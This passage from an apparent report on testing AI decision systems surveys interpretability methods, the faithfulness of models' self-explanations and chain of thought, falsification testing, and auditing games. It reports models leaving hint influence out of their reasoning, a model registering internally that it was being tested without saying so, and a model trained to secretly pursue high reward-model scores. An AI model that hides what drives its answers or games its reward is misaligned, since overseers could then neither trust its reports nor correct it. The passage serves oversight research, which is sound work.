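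*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies directions in models' activations that represent a person's expertise, and shows that pushing activations along them changes decisions in the same hiring task. Changing only an applicant's demographic details also shifts the activations along these directions, sometimes in models that pass behavioural tests for bias. The shift could be harmless, or it could be an early sign of differences in decisions that appear only under other conditions, as they did when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details. Testers would have to vary those conditions to find out.

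*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) links such internal differences to training. It reports that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. The later training stage meant to make models helpful and harmless shifts the internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, and the representations of gender and race towards higher chances.

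### Predicting what an unedited network will do

A recovered mechanism is most valuable to a tester if it predicts what the unmodified network will do in situations nobody has tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such predictions are also the strongest test of an interpretation. In its example, a translation system has to choose a grammatical gender, and researchers might conclude either that it represents gender directly or that it uses a person's profession as a proxy. Repeating the original experiment can confirm both readings equally well. The two readings predict different behavior only on unfamiliar inputs, such as a text in which the members of a profession are not of the usual sex.

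The bracket-counting circuit that OpenAI researchers found in 2025 passed a test of this kind, because they predicted that it would fail on long lists before they saw it fail. The prediction was about an unedited network, so it is better evidence for a tester than the Sokoban or hiring result. But the network was tiny, and its developers had trained it to be readable.

There is less evidence for large models. Researchers often study a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original, and draw graphs of how its components influence one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that predictions from these graphs are limited by how well the replacement matches the original. It found no separate audit of how faithful the graphs are.

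### Many explanations for one network

An intervention may confirm one hypothesis without ruling out others. To test how serious this problem is, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network can calculate this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

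Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly with the rest deleted. They found 85 circuits, with a total of 45,543 consistent interpretations as logical steps, or about 536 per circuit on average. They then worked in reverse, starting with two candidate calculations and looking for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each calculation.

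The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate.

One could reply that a tester doesn't need a unique explanation. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same motions. Likewise, if two accounts of the loan network predict the same decision on every possible application, it makes no difference to applicants which is right. Many of the rival explanations of the XOR network also place the same calculation in different parts of the network, which doesn't affect a prediction.

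This reply works only where the explanations agree. Researchers can check all four basic inputs to the XOR network, but they can't check every input to a car or a hiring model, so two explanations that fit every test may still make different predictions about a new situation. Testers should then look for a case where the predictions differ, as with the two swaps in the loan example.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to large networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as tasks were added, up to about four, possibly because the networks had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations too. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the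 problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction depends on a map between the network's activations and the hypothesis's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any hypothesis fits almost any network that gives the right answers.

The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the whole input from the activations, calculate what the hypothesis predicts, and set the activations to values that produce that output. The network's output then matches the hypothesis perfectly, but only because the map has done the calculation.

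Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They hypothesized that the network detects whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. With a complicated map, the accuracy of the interchange interventions reached 100% even in language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

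Testers can reduce the risk of finding a mechanism that isn't there by allowing only simple maps. With linear maps, the match in the same experiment became nearly perfect only after the network was fully trained, and it followed the network's actual ability much more closely. But Sutter and colleagues warn that there is no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't, so a map that is too simple may miss a real mechanism.

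Another defence is to test the map on inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the complicated map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned the names instead of a general way to read the network. Testers can also apply the same method to an untrained network. If the method finds the hypothesised mechanism there too, finding it in the trained network is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

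This objection applies less to the Sokoban and hiring studies. Both used linear methods, which were not powerful enough to solve the task themselves. Both also tested their methods on new material, specially designed levels in the Sokoban study and real CVs in the hiring study.

### Mechanisms that cover only part of the behaviour

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the network's performance on a task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose the loan network sometimes refuses people who can cover their debts because their forms list the debt first. A circuit that adds income to savings and compares the sum with the debt correctly approves these people. It scores well on loan decisions but leaves out the effect of the form's order, which causes the network's mistakes.

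Testers often care most about those cases. One remedy is to run the circuit on inputs where the network is known to fail and check whether the circuit fails in the same way. If it doesn't, some part of the network outside the circuit influences the choice.

Explanations can also be too coarse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes two groups of behaviour that seemed to share a mechanism until circuit analysis showed that each had its own. The paper also distinguishes the proportion of behaviours that researchers can explain from the quality of those explanations. Researchers who find an impressive circuit for one task learn little about how many other tasks would yield one.

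Knowing part of a mechanism may still be enough for a particular purpose. Karvonen and Marks reduced the effect of race on hiring without knowing how the models weigh experience, but they could not predict whom the models would recommend. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls for shared rules that specify which claims each kind of finding supports and which questions it leaves unresolved. Without such rules, a reader may easily mistake an account of one influence for an account of the whole decision.

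### The state of the field in late 2026

The original aim was to reverse-engineer entire networks. One obstacle is that many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express the activations as combinations of a few features from a very long list. By mid-2024, these worked on models with billions of weights.

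In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using this research for safety. One difficulty with sparse autoencoders is that the features they learn can change from one training run to the next.

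Two leading teams have moved away from the original ambition of giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of course in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had made a similar change because a complete account had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

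According to Lindsey, the need for internal methods is nevertheless growing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of that reasoning. Investigators of recent misbehaviour by AI systems also want to know which features of the situation led to it, and a decision model identifies those features.

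Anthropic has made more progress with tools that translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first copy describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its answers did not mention this.

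The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Even an accurate description, like a probe, shows only that the information is present. Testers still need to intervene to find out whether the model acts on it. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

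Some researchers are more hopeful about the original ambition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence, and that the confusing neurons in the image network resulted mostly from its architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, but presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, testers will have a much better list of candidate drivers inside the network, but will still have to intervene to find out which ones drive a particular choice.

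## Using the system's own explanations

A language model can put reasons into words, so the company could ask the hiring model why it ranked one bookkeeper above another. This takes one more query, and the answer may mention a factor that nobody had listed as a candidate driver, such as a cover letter addressed to the wrong company.

Psychologists have long doubted people's explanations of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. People can explain a choice from general knowledge of why anyone would make it, without observing what caused it. A language model has learned from many written explanations, so it can also produce a sensible reason for almost any ranking. Its stated reason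 is therefore a hypothesis about what drove the choice.

### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it cites the factors that would change the decision if someone altered them. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities, was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

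To measure this over many questions, they proceeded as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages and genders.
2. It rewrites the question several times, each time changing or removing one concept.
3. The researchers put every version to the tested model 50 times and record its answers and explanations.
4. For each concept, they calculate how far the change moved the answers.
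5. They count how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.
6. They calculate the correlation between the results of steps 4 and 5 across all concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If *P*(*y*) is the chance of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) the chance after the change, the effect is

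Σ*ᵧ* *P*′(*y*) ln[*P*′(*y*)/*P*(*y*)].

For the nurses, this is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. A concept that makes no difference has an effect of 0, so gender had a clear effect, although its mention rate was zero.

Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One asked for help with the measurements while the other checked the oven, and the model had to decide who was "generally incompetent". These are the results for two of the models:

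| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models almost always answered that the question could not be settled, and gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth had apparently triggered a refusal to judge, perhaps because of safety training, and the explanations left this out.

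The score was −0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored well because its explanations cited the men's tasks, which did affect its answers, although they almost never mentioned wealth. Testers should therefore look at each concept as well as the overall score. The score is also very uncertain because it is based on only three concepts, even though Matton and colleagues pooled information across questions to make it more stable.

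On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's choice without the model mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

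*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same types of hint on 12 reasoning models with public weights. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for one type. These figures are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

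A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models suppress what they recognise. The gap may also arise because a final answer is a summary and leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, testers should read the reasoning if the developer lets them see it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for it with pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model may answer yes to both and support each answer with a different argument.

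When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, testers can cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly between tasks.

A model's written reasoning may determine its answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. Suppose an applicant's first name leads a hiring model to write a harsher paragraph about their experience, and the model then ranks them according to that paragraph. Editing the paragraph would change the ranking, so the written reasoning is a cause of the ranking. But testers would have to change the name to discover that it led to the harsher wording.

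### Training models to report their weights

Other evidence is more favourable. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences and tested whether the models could report them. They invented 100 characters with choices to make, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. For each character, they drew random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth might dislike high ceilings. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

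The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the models' new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the higher correlations.

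Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

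A correlation of 0.74 means that the reports account for about 55% of the variation in the weights, so they are useful but can still be badly wrong about a single attribute. Freedman and Toni found that named and inferred attributes matched 61% of the time, which is also well above chance but far from perfect. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with a few listed attributes, and they do not know whether the models examine their own processing, since training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports.

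### Predicting new cases

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another AI system sees the answer and guesses what the model will conclude about a patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

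The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10/30, or 33%. Averaged over five predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which was a gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

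Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in messier cases. An AI agent searched models' responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour and investigated each case by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

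Predictors then had to judge whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. The models' own explanations helped none of the five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to produce explanations like those from the investigations. These helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Differences between the two studies could explain the results. Each patient in Mayne and colleagues' study has a short list of features, so an explanation is likely to mention the one that changes. Karvonen and colleagues used long conversations, which contain far more possible causes. They also selected behaviour that looked surprising, for which a conventional explanation is least likely to be right. The hiring task lies between these settings, so the company would have to measure the gain on its own applications.

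The evidence is also mixed on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the gain from a model's own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the gain from explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, but the models did no better than a different model trained on the same data. Testers looking for hypotheses can therefore ask other models too.

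*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictors often seem to solve the task themselves instead of using the explanation. Some scored above 70% without seeing any explanation or any example of the model's behaviour. A high score therefore means little without this no-explanation baseline, which both of the other studies included. A small gain over the baseline is also ambiguous, because the explanation may be poor or the predictor may have ignored it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human users as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

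### Descriptions of activations

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without requiring anyone to ask the model for its reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in three Claude models' activations from the descriptions alone.

A false description can also produce a good reconstruction. One text was about Korean historical records, and its description named a source that the text never mentioned. The wrong name still conveyed the topic, which helps the reconstruction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims in descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders. The original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet an AI judge that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text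 from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

A claim that the text does not support can still be true of the model, which may represent something the text only suggests. This possibility does not excuse invented names and quotations. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

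Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model assumed the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the difference between the two versions into activations, and added these to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

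Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description may correctly identify a state but be wrong about what the state does. For example, some descriptions suggest that a model believes it is being tested, and these become less common when researchers make the prompts more realistic. But the same drop would occur if the state only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting. Testers could separate these possibilities by varying the wording and the format independently.

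Some evidence supports using these tools to find candidate drivers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests such as identifying a writer's native language from an essay in English. The model Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. But in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, neither these autoencoders nor two other tools for reading activations helped predict the effects of edits. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they explicitly stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

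### When a stated reason may enter the decision model

Testers can add a stated reason to the list of candidate drivers immediately, whether it comes from an answer, written reasoning or a description of activations. They should add it to the decision model only after they have changed the factor and seen the decision change as predicted. For the hiring model, they could proceed as follows:

1. They collect reasons for many rankings and add every new factor to the list. They do not remove factors that the model never mentions.
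2. They turn each reason into a prediction before testing it, such as "without the accounting qualification, this applicant will reach the top five much less often".
3. They change only that factor and run each version 50 times in fresh conversations, so that the model cannot try to be consistent with its earlier explanation. With 50 runs of each version, chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points.
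4. For comparison, they make a similar-sized edit that should not matter.
5. If the ranking stays the same, they also change the factors that usually accompany the named one. The model may infer the qualification from a job title, for example, in which case removing only the qualification would hide its influence.
6. They put the measured effect into the decision model, whatever weight the explanation gave it.

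The measured effect may be more complicated than the stated reason. Gemma's mistake about randomNum did come from the parameter names, but mostly from the two names together. The error rate was 87% with "max" and "min", 17% when the agent replaced only "max", and 7% when it replaced only "min". Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the rate only from 87% to 73%. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2 in AI model fees, so testers can usually afford to check the explanation when a system works with text.

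Testers cannot cleanly test some stated reasons by editing the prompt. For example, if a system says it acted as it did because it believed it was being tested, no prompt edit will change only that belief. Testers can try activation patching, but the reason should stay out of the decision model until an intervention confirms it.

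## Trying to prove the model wrong

Testers who have recovered a decision model still have to check whether it is right. They can't test it in every situation, so they look for predictions that fail. This can take many tests, but a quick check beforehand may make most of them unnecessary.

### Screening before full verification

People may call a decision model good because it predicts the system correctly, or because a system that decided this way could do its job. Porter and colleagues treat these as separate questions and would ask the second one early, since it takes much less evidence to show that something will obviously fail than to show that it will succeed.

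Suppose that, according to a decision model, a car finds the edge of the road by detecting painted lines. It is clear without a test that this will fail on gravel. If the car is meant for country roads, its developers should redesign it before full verification, but if it is meant only for motorways, the testers can continue.

Where the answer is less obvious, Porter and colleagues suggest running the decision model in a crude simulation or comparing it with decision methods known to work, including human and animal perception. For example, vision systems trained on flat, still pictures often fail to recognise an object from a new angle, while systems trained on moving, three-dimensional scenes do not have this problem. A decision model based on flat outlines is therefore a bad sign in a robot that has to walk around things.

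Screening relies on a decision model that nobody has verified yet. If the model is wrong, developers might redesign a car that would have worked without changes. One drive on an unpainted test track is an easy precaution. If the car stays on the track, the testers need a new model and the developers can leave the car as it is.

### Surprises and failures

Testers usually search for places where a system's behaviour goes from good to bad. Porter and colleagues want them to search for places where their predictions go from accurate to inaccurate. The two searches overlap only in part:

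| | The model predicted it | The model did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the edge | Fits the model | The model is wrong, though nobody is hurt |
| The car misses the edge | Fits the model, but the car needs repairs or restrictions | The model is wrong and the car is dangerous |

Suppose the testers believe that a car detects only rises in the ground, and it then stops at a cliff. Stopping was safe, but the testers no longer know what the car responds to. It may have detected a guard rail, in which case it will not stop at a cliff without one. The testers will miss this danger if they record a pass and don't investigate why the car stopped.

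Failures still matter most for safety. A car that unexpectedly leaves the road deserves more attention than one that unexpectedly indicates too early, so testers need to search for failures as well as surprises. They can also rank surprises by the harm that the same mistake in the model could cause elsewhere. The early indicator then ranks low, but the unexpected stop at the cliff ranks high because a mistake about how the car finds edges could be fatal on the next road.

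### From prediction to revision

The work goes in rounds:

1. The testers write down what each rival model predicts, as a probability, before they run the test. Almost any result looks reasonable afterwards to someone who has not committed to a prediction.
2. They choose a test on which the rival models disagree.
3. They run it and record what the system's sensors received as well as what the scene looked like to a person.
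4. If the result is a surprise, they find out why.
5. They revise the model and test it on new cases. The cases that prompted the revision cannot also confirm it.

Porter and colleagues expect testers to go through several rounds. The first model may have the wrong features, or combine the right ones too simply.

### The kerb and the cliff

The car that may have learned to detect rises in the ground instead of road edges shows why the choice of test matters so much. Under the edge model, the car detects the edge of the road itself. Under the elevation model, it detects only a rise. Suppose the models predict the following chances of detection:

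| | Edge model | Elevation model |
|---|---|---|
| Road with a kerb | 98% | 98% |
| Road beside a cliff | 95% | 5% |

Testers weigh a result by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one model divided by its probability under the other. At a kerb, the ratio is 98/98 = 1 for a detection and 2/2 = 1 for a miss. Neither result favours either model, so even a million kerb tests would not show which is right.

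At a cliff, the probability of a miss is 95% under the elevation model and 5% under the edge model. One miss therefore favours the elevation model by 95/5, or 19 to 1. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so two misses favour it by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1.

How sure the testers should then be also depends on what they believed before the test. If they thought the edge model was nine times as likely as the elevation model, one miss changes the odds to 19 to 9 in favour of the elevation model, a probability of about 68%. A second independent miss raises it to about 98%.

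The misses have to be independent, though. If the testers return to the same cliff in the same light with the same software, the second result may be almost certain to repeat the first, which would leave the ratio close to 19. They would learn more by testing at a different cliff.

The testers may not need a real cliff, because the models also make different predictions about a low hump across the road. The elevation model predicts that the car will treat the hump as an edge, and the edge model predicts that it will drive over it. The hump test is much safer, and it also helps because a car could miss cliffs for an unrelated reason, such as a camera angle that makes drops hard to see. A car that misses cliffs and also refuses to cross humps fits the elevation model much better than one that only misses cliffs.

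A likelihood ratio compares two models and can't show that either is right. Suppose the car detects the edge at five of ten independent cliffs. The ratio is 1, but under each model this result had a probability of only about 6 in 100,000, so both models are almost certainly wrong. The testers should look at what the five detected cliffs had in common. If pale sand lay beyond the road at those five and dark rock at the others, the car may be responding to contrast, and the next test should vary the colour of the ground.

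### Choosing tests in sequence

With many possible tests, it helps to calculate in advance how much each is likely to reveal. Porter and colleagues mention Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as one criterion that other fields use to design experiments. If one of two models has probability *p* of being right, the uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Two equally likely models give an uncertainty of 1 bit. After one cliff test, whatever the result, one model has a probability of 95% and the uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the test provides 0.71 bits of information. A kerb test provides none. A test with a shallow ditch, where the models predict detection rates of 80% and 40%, provides 0.12 bits on average. If a cliff test costs ten times as much as a ditch test, ditch tests provide more information for the same money.

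The value of each possible test changes after every result. Once two misses at different cliffs have nearly settled the choice between edge and elevation, testing at a third cliff adds little, and the testers should turn to whatever is now most uncertain. Porter and colleagues point out that military testers often design large test events years in advance, which rules out choosing tests this way. Industry has planned experiments in sequence for decades, but some problems remain for decision systems, such as how to screen factors that come in categories instead of amounts.

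Testers can also use a causal model to choose tests. Giamattei, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Reasoning-Based Software Testing*, treat each possible test as an intervention on the model. A computer estimates the effect of setting a variable to a certain value, runs only the most promising test, and updates the causal model with the result. They suggest first choosing interventions that reduce uncertainty about the model, then gradually switching to ones likely to cause failures.

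Their experiment tested only the search for failures. They described driving scenes in a simulator by 16 variables, such as road type and weather, and built a first causal model from 100 random tests. In two-hour sessions, repeated 20 times, their method caused significantly more collisions than either a search guided by machine learning or one that spread its tests out. Choosing a test took 1.44 seconds on average, compared with about seven minutes to run one. Since a session fits fewer than twenty tests, it is worth spending a little extra time choosing each one.

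### Automated search for failures

Engineers already have many programs that search for a system's failures without a model of how it decides. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

Random search is slow when failures are rare, so these programs use a score to measure how close each run came to failure. For two aircraft, the score could be the smallest distance between them. The program changes the wind or the other pilot's movements, keeps the changes that bring the aircraft closer, and repeats this until they pass too close. To avoid far-fetched failures, it can also reward likely events, or penalise simulated drivers who break traffic laws.

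Corso and colleagues use "falsification" for the first task, which tries to disprove the claim that the system is safe. Porter and colleagues want to falsify the decision model. The same programs can do both if testers change the score. They can replace the distance to a collision with the difference between what the decision model predicted and what the system did, such as the gap between predicted and actual stopping distance. The program then searches for cases that the model predicted badly. Testers who keep the usual score should compare every failure the program finds with the decision model's prediction, because a failure that the model predicted is no evidence against it.

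A search of this kind deliberately picks bad cases, so its failure count doesn't directly measure how often the system will fail in use. Corso and colleagues describe importance sampling, which corrects for this by weighting each case by how likely it is in reality.

### Explaining a surprise

A wrong prediction does not always mean a wrong model. If a camera failed just before the cliff, the wrong prediction is little evidence about what the car does with a working camera. Porter and colleagues therefore want to know why a prediction was wrong before they count it against a decision model.

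Testers can narrow down the cause as follows:

1. They check the sensor record. If the camera was blank, they repair it and run the test again.
2. If the sensors worked, they feed exactly the same recorded input to the software several times. Results that vary point to randomness in the software, which the model has to express as a probability.
3. If the results are the same every time, they change one feature of the input at a time until the behaviour changes.
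4. In a modular system, they also trace the error back through the modules, because the decision model may be wrong about only one of them.

Testers should decide beforehand what counts as a sensor fault and apply the rule to every run, including those that went as predicted. If they look for faults only after unwelcome results, they can blame a fault for every failed prediction and keep a wrong model indefinitely.

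Test results can also differ from a correct model's predictions by chance. A model that correctly predicts 95% detection will be wrong about once in 20 independent runs, so a single miss is no reason to revise it. The chance of three or more misses is 7.5%, and the chance of four or more is 1.6%. Four misses would therefore be good evidence against a single prediction. But someone who checks 100 such predictions should expect one or two of them to go this badly by chance alone, and should repeat those tests before changing the model.

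Successes need the same treatment. A system may reach its goal through a mistake that happened to work, and Porter and colleagues want testers to be able to distinguish this from skill.

### Simple baselines and scrambled controls

A method for recovering decision models can be faulty even when the model it produces scores well. On roads with kerbs, the elevation model correctly predicts 98% of the car's behaviour. So does the rule "the car always detects the edge", which contains no information about how the car decides. Testers should therefore report how much better their model predicts than the simplest rule they can think of.

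In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to tools that look inside language models. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed features. An AI system saw ten random cases with their answers and had to predict the answers to the other 90. In some trials, it also received the output of one tool that looks inside the model.

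The researchers had trained some of the language models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false rule, and some to give no explanation. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examines the model's internals. When they were false or missing, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These estimate how much a small change to each feature would shift the answer. Other tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit and mostly reflected which features were in the input rather than which ones drove the decision.

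However, the ten cases were random, and a tester can usually choose which cases to try. If a rule depends on a single feature, a tester can identify that feature with 11 well-chosen cases, made up of one starting case and ten variations, each with a different feature moved to its opposite extreme. The results therefore show what internal tools add to a small random sample, and the tools might add less to a good experiment.

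Running a method on an untrained network exposed overly complicated maps in causal abstraction, and the same check is useful for other methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar to those for trained models. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the features an autoencoder finds matter to the network's calculations. Heap and colleagues recommend running such randomised controls routinely.

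The company with the hiring model can do something similar without looking inside the model. It shuffles the decisions among the applications, so that no feature predicts them except by chance, and repeats its whole analysis. If career breaks or qualifications still appear to drive the decisions, the analysis would probably have found drivers in any data.

Barez and colleagues also recommend testing whether findings are stable. Researchers should repeat an analysis with different random starting points and reworded inputs, and separate the findings that recur from those that don't. They should report every measure, including the unfavourable ones.

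### Blind trials with planted drivers

The most direct check is to hide a known driver in a system and see whether testers who don't know what it is can find it. AI researchers call this an auditing game.

In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams of researchers investigated a language model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the automated system that rates a model's answers during training. Three of the teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

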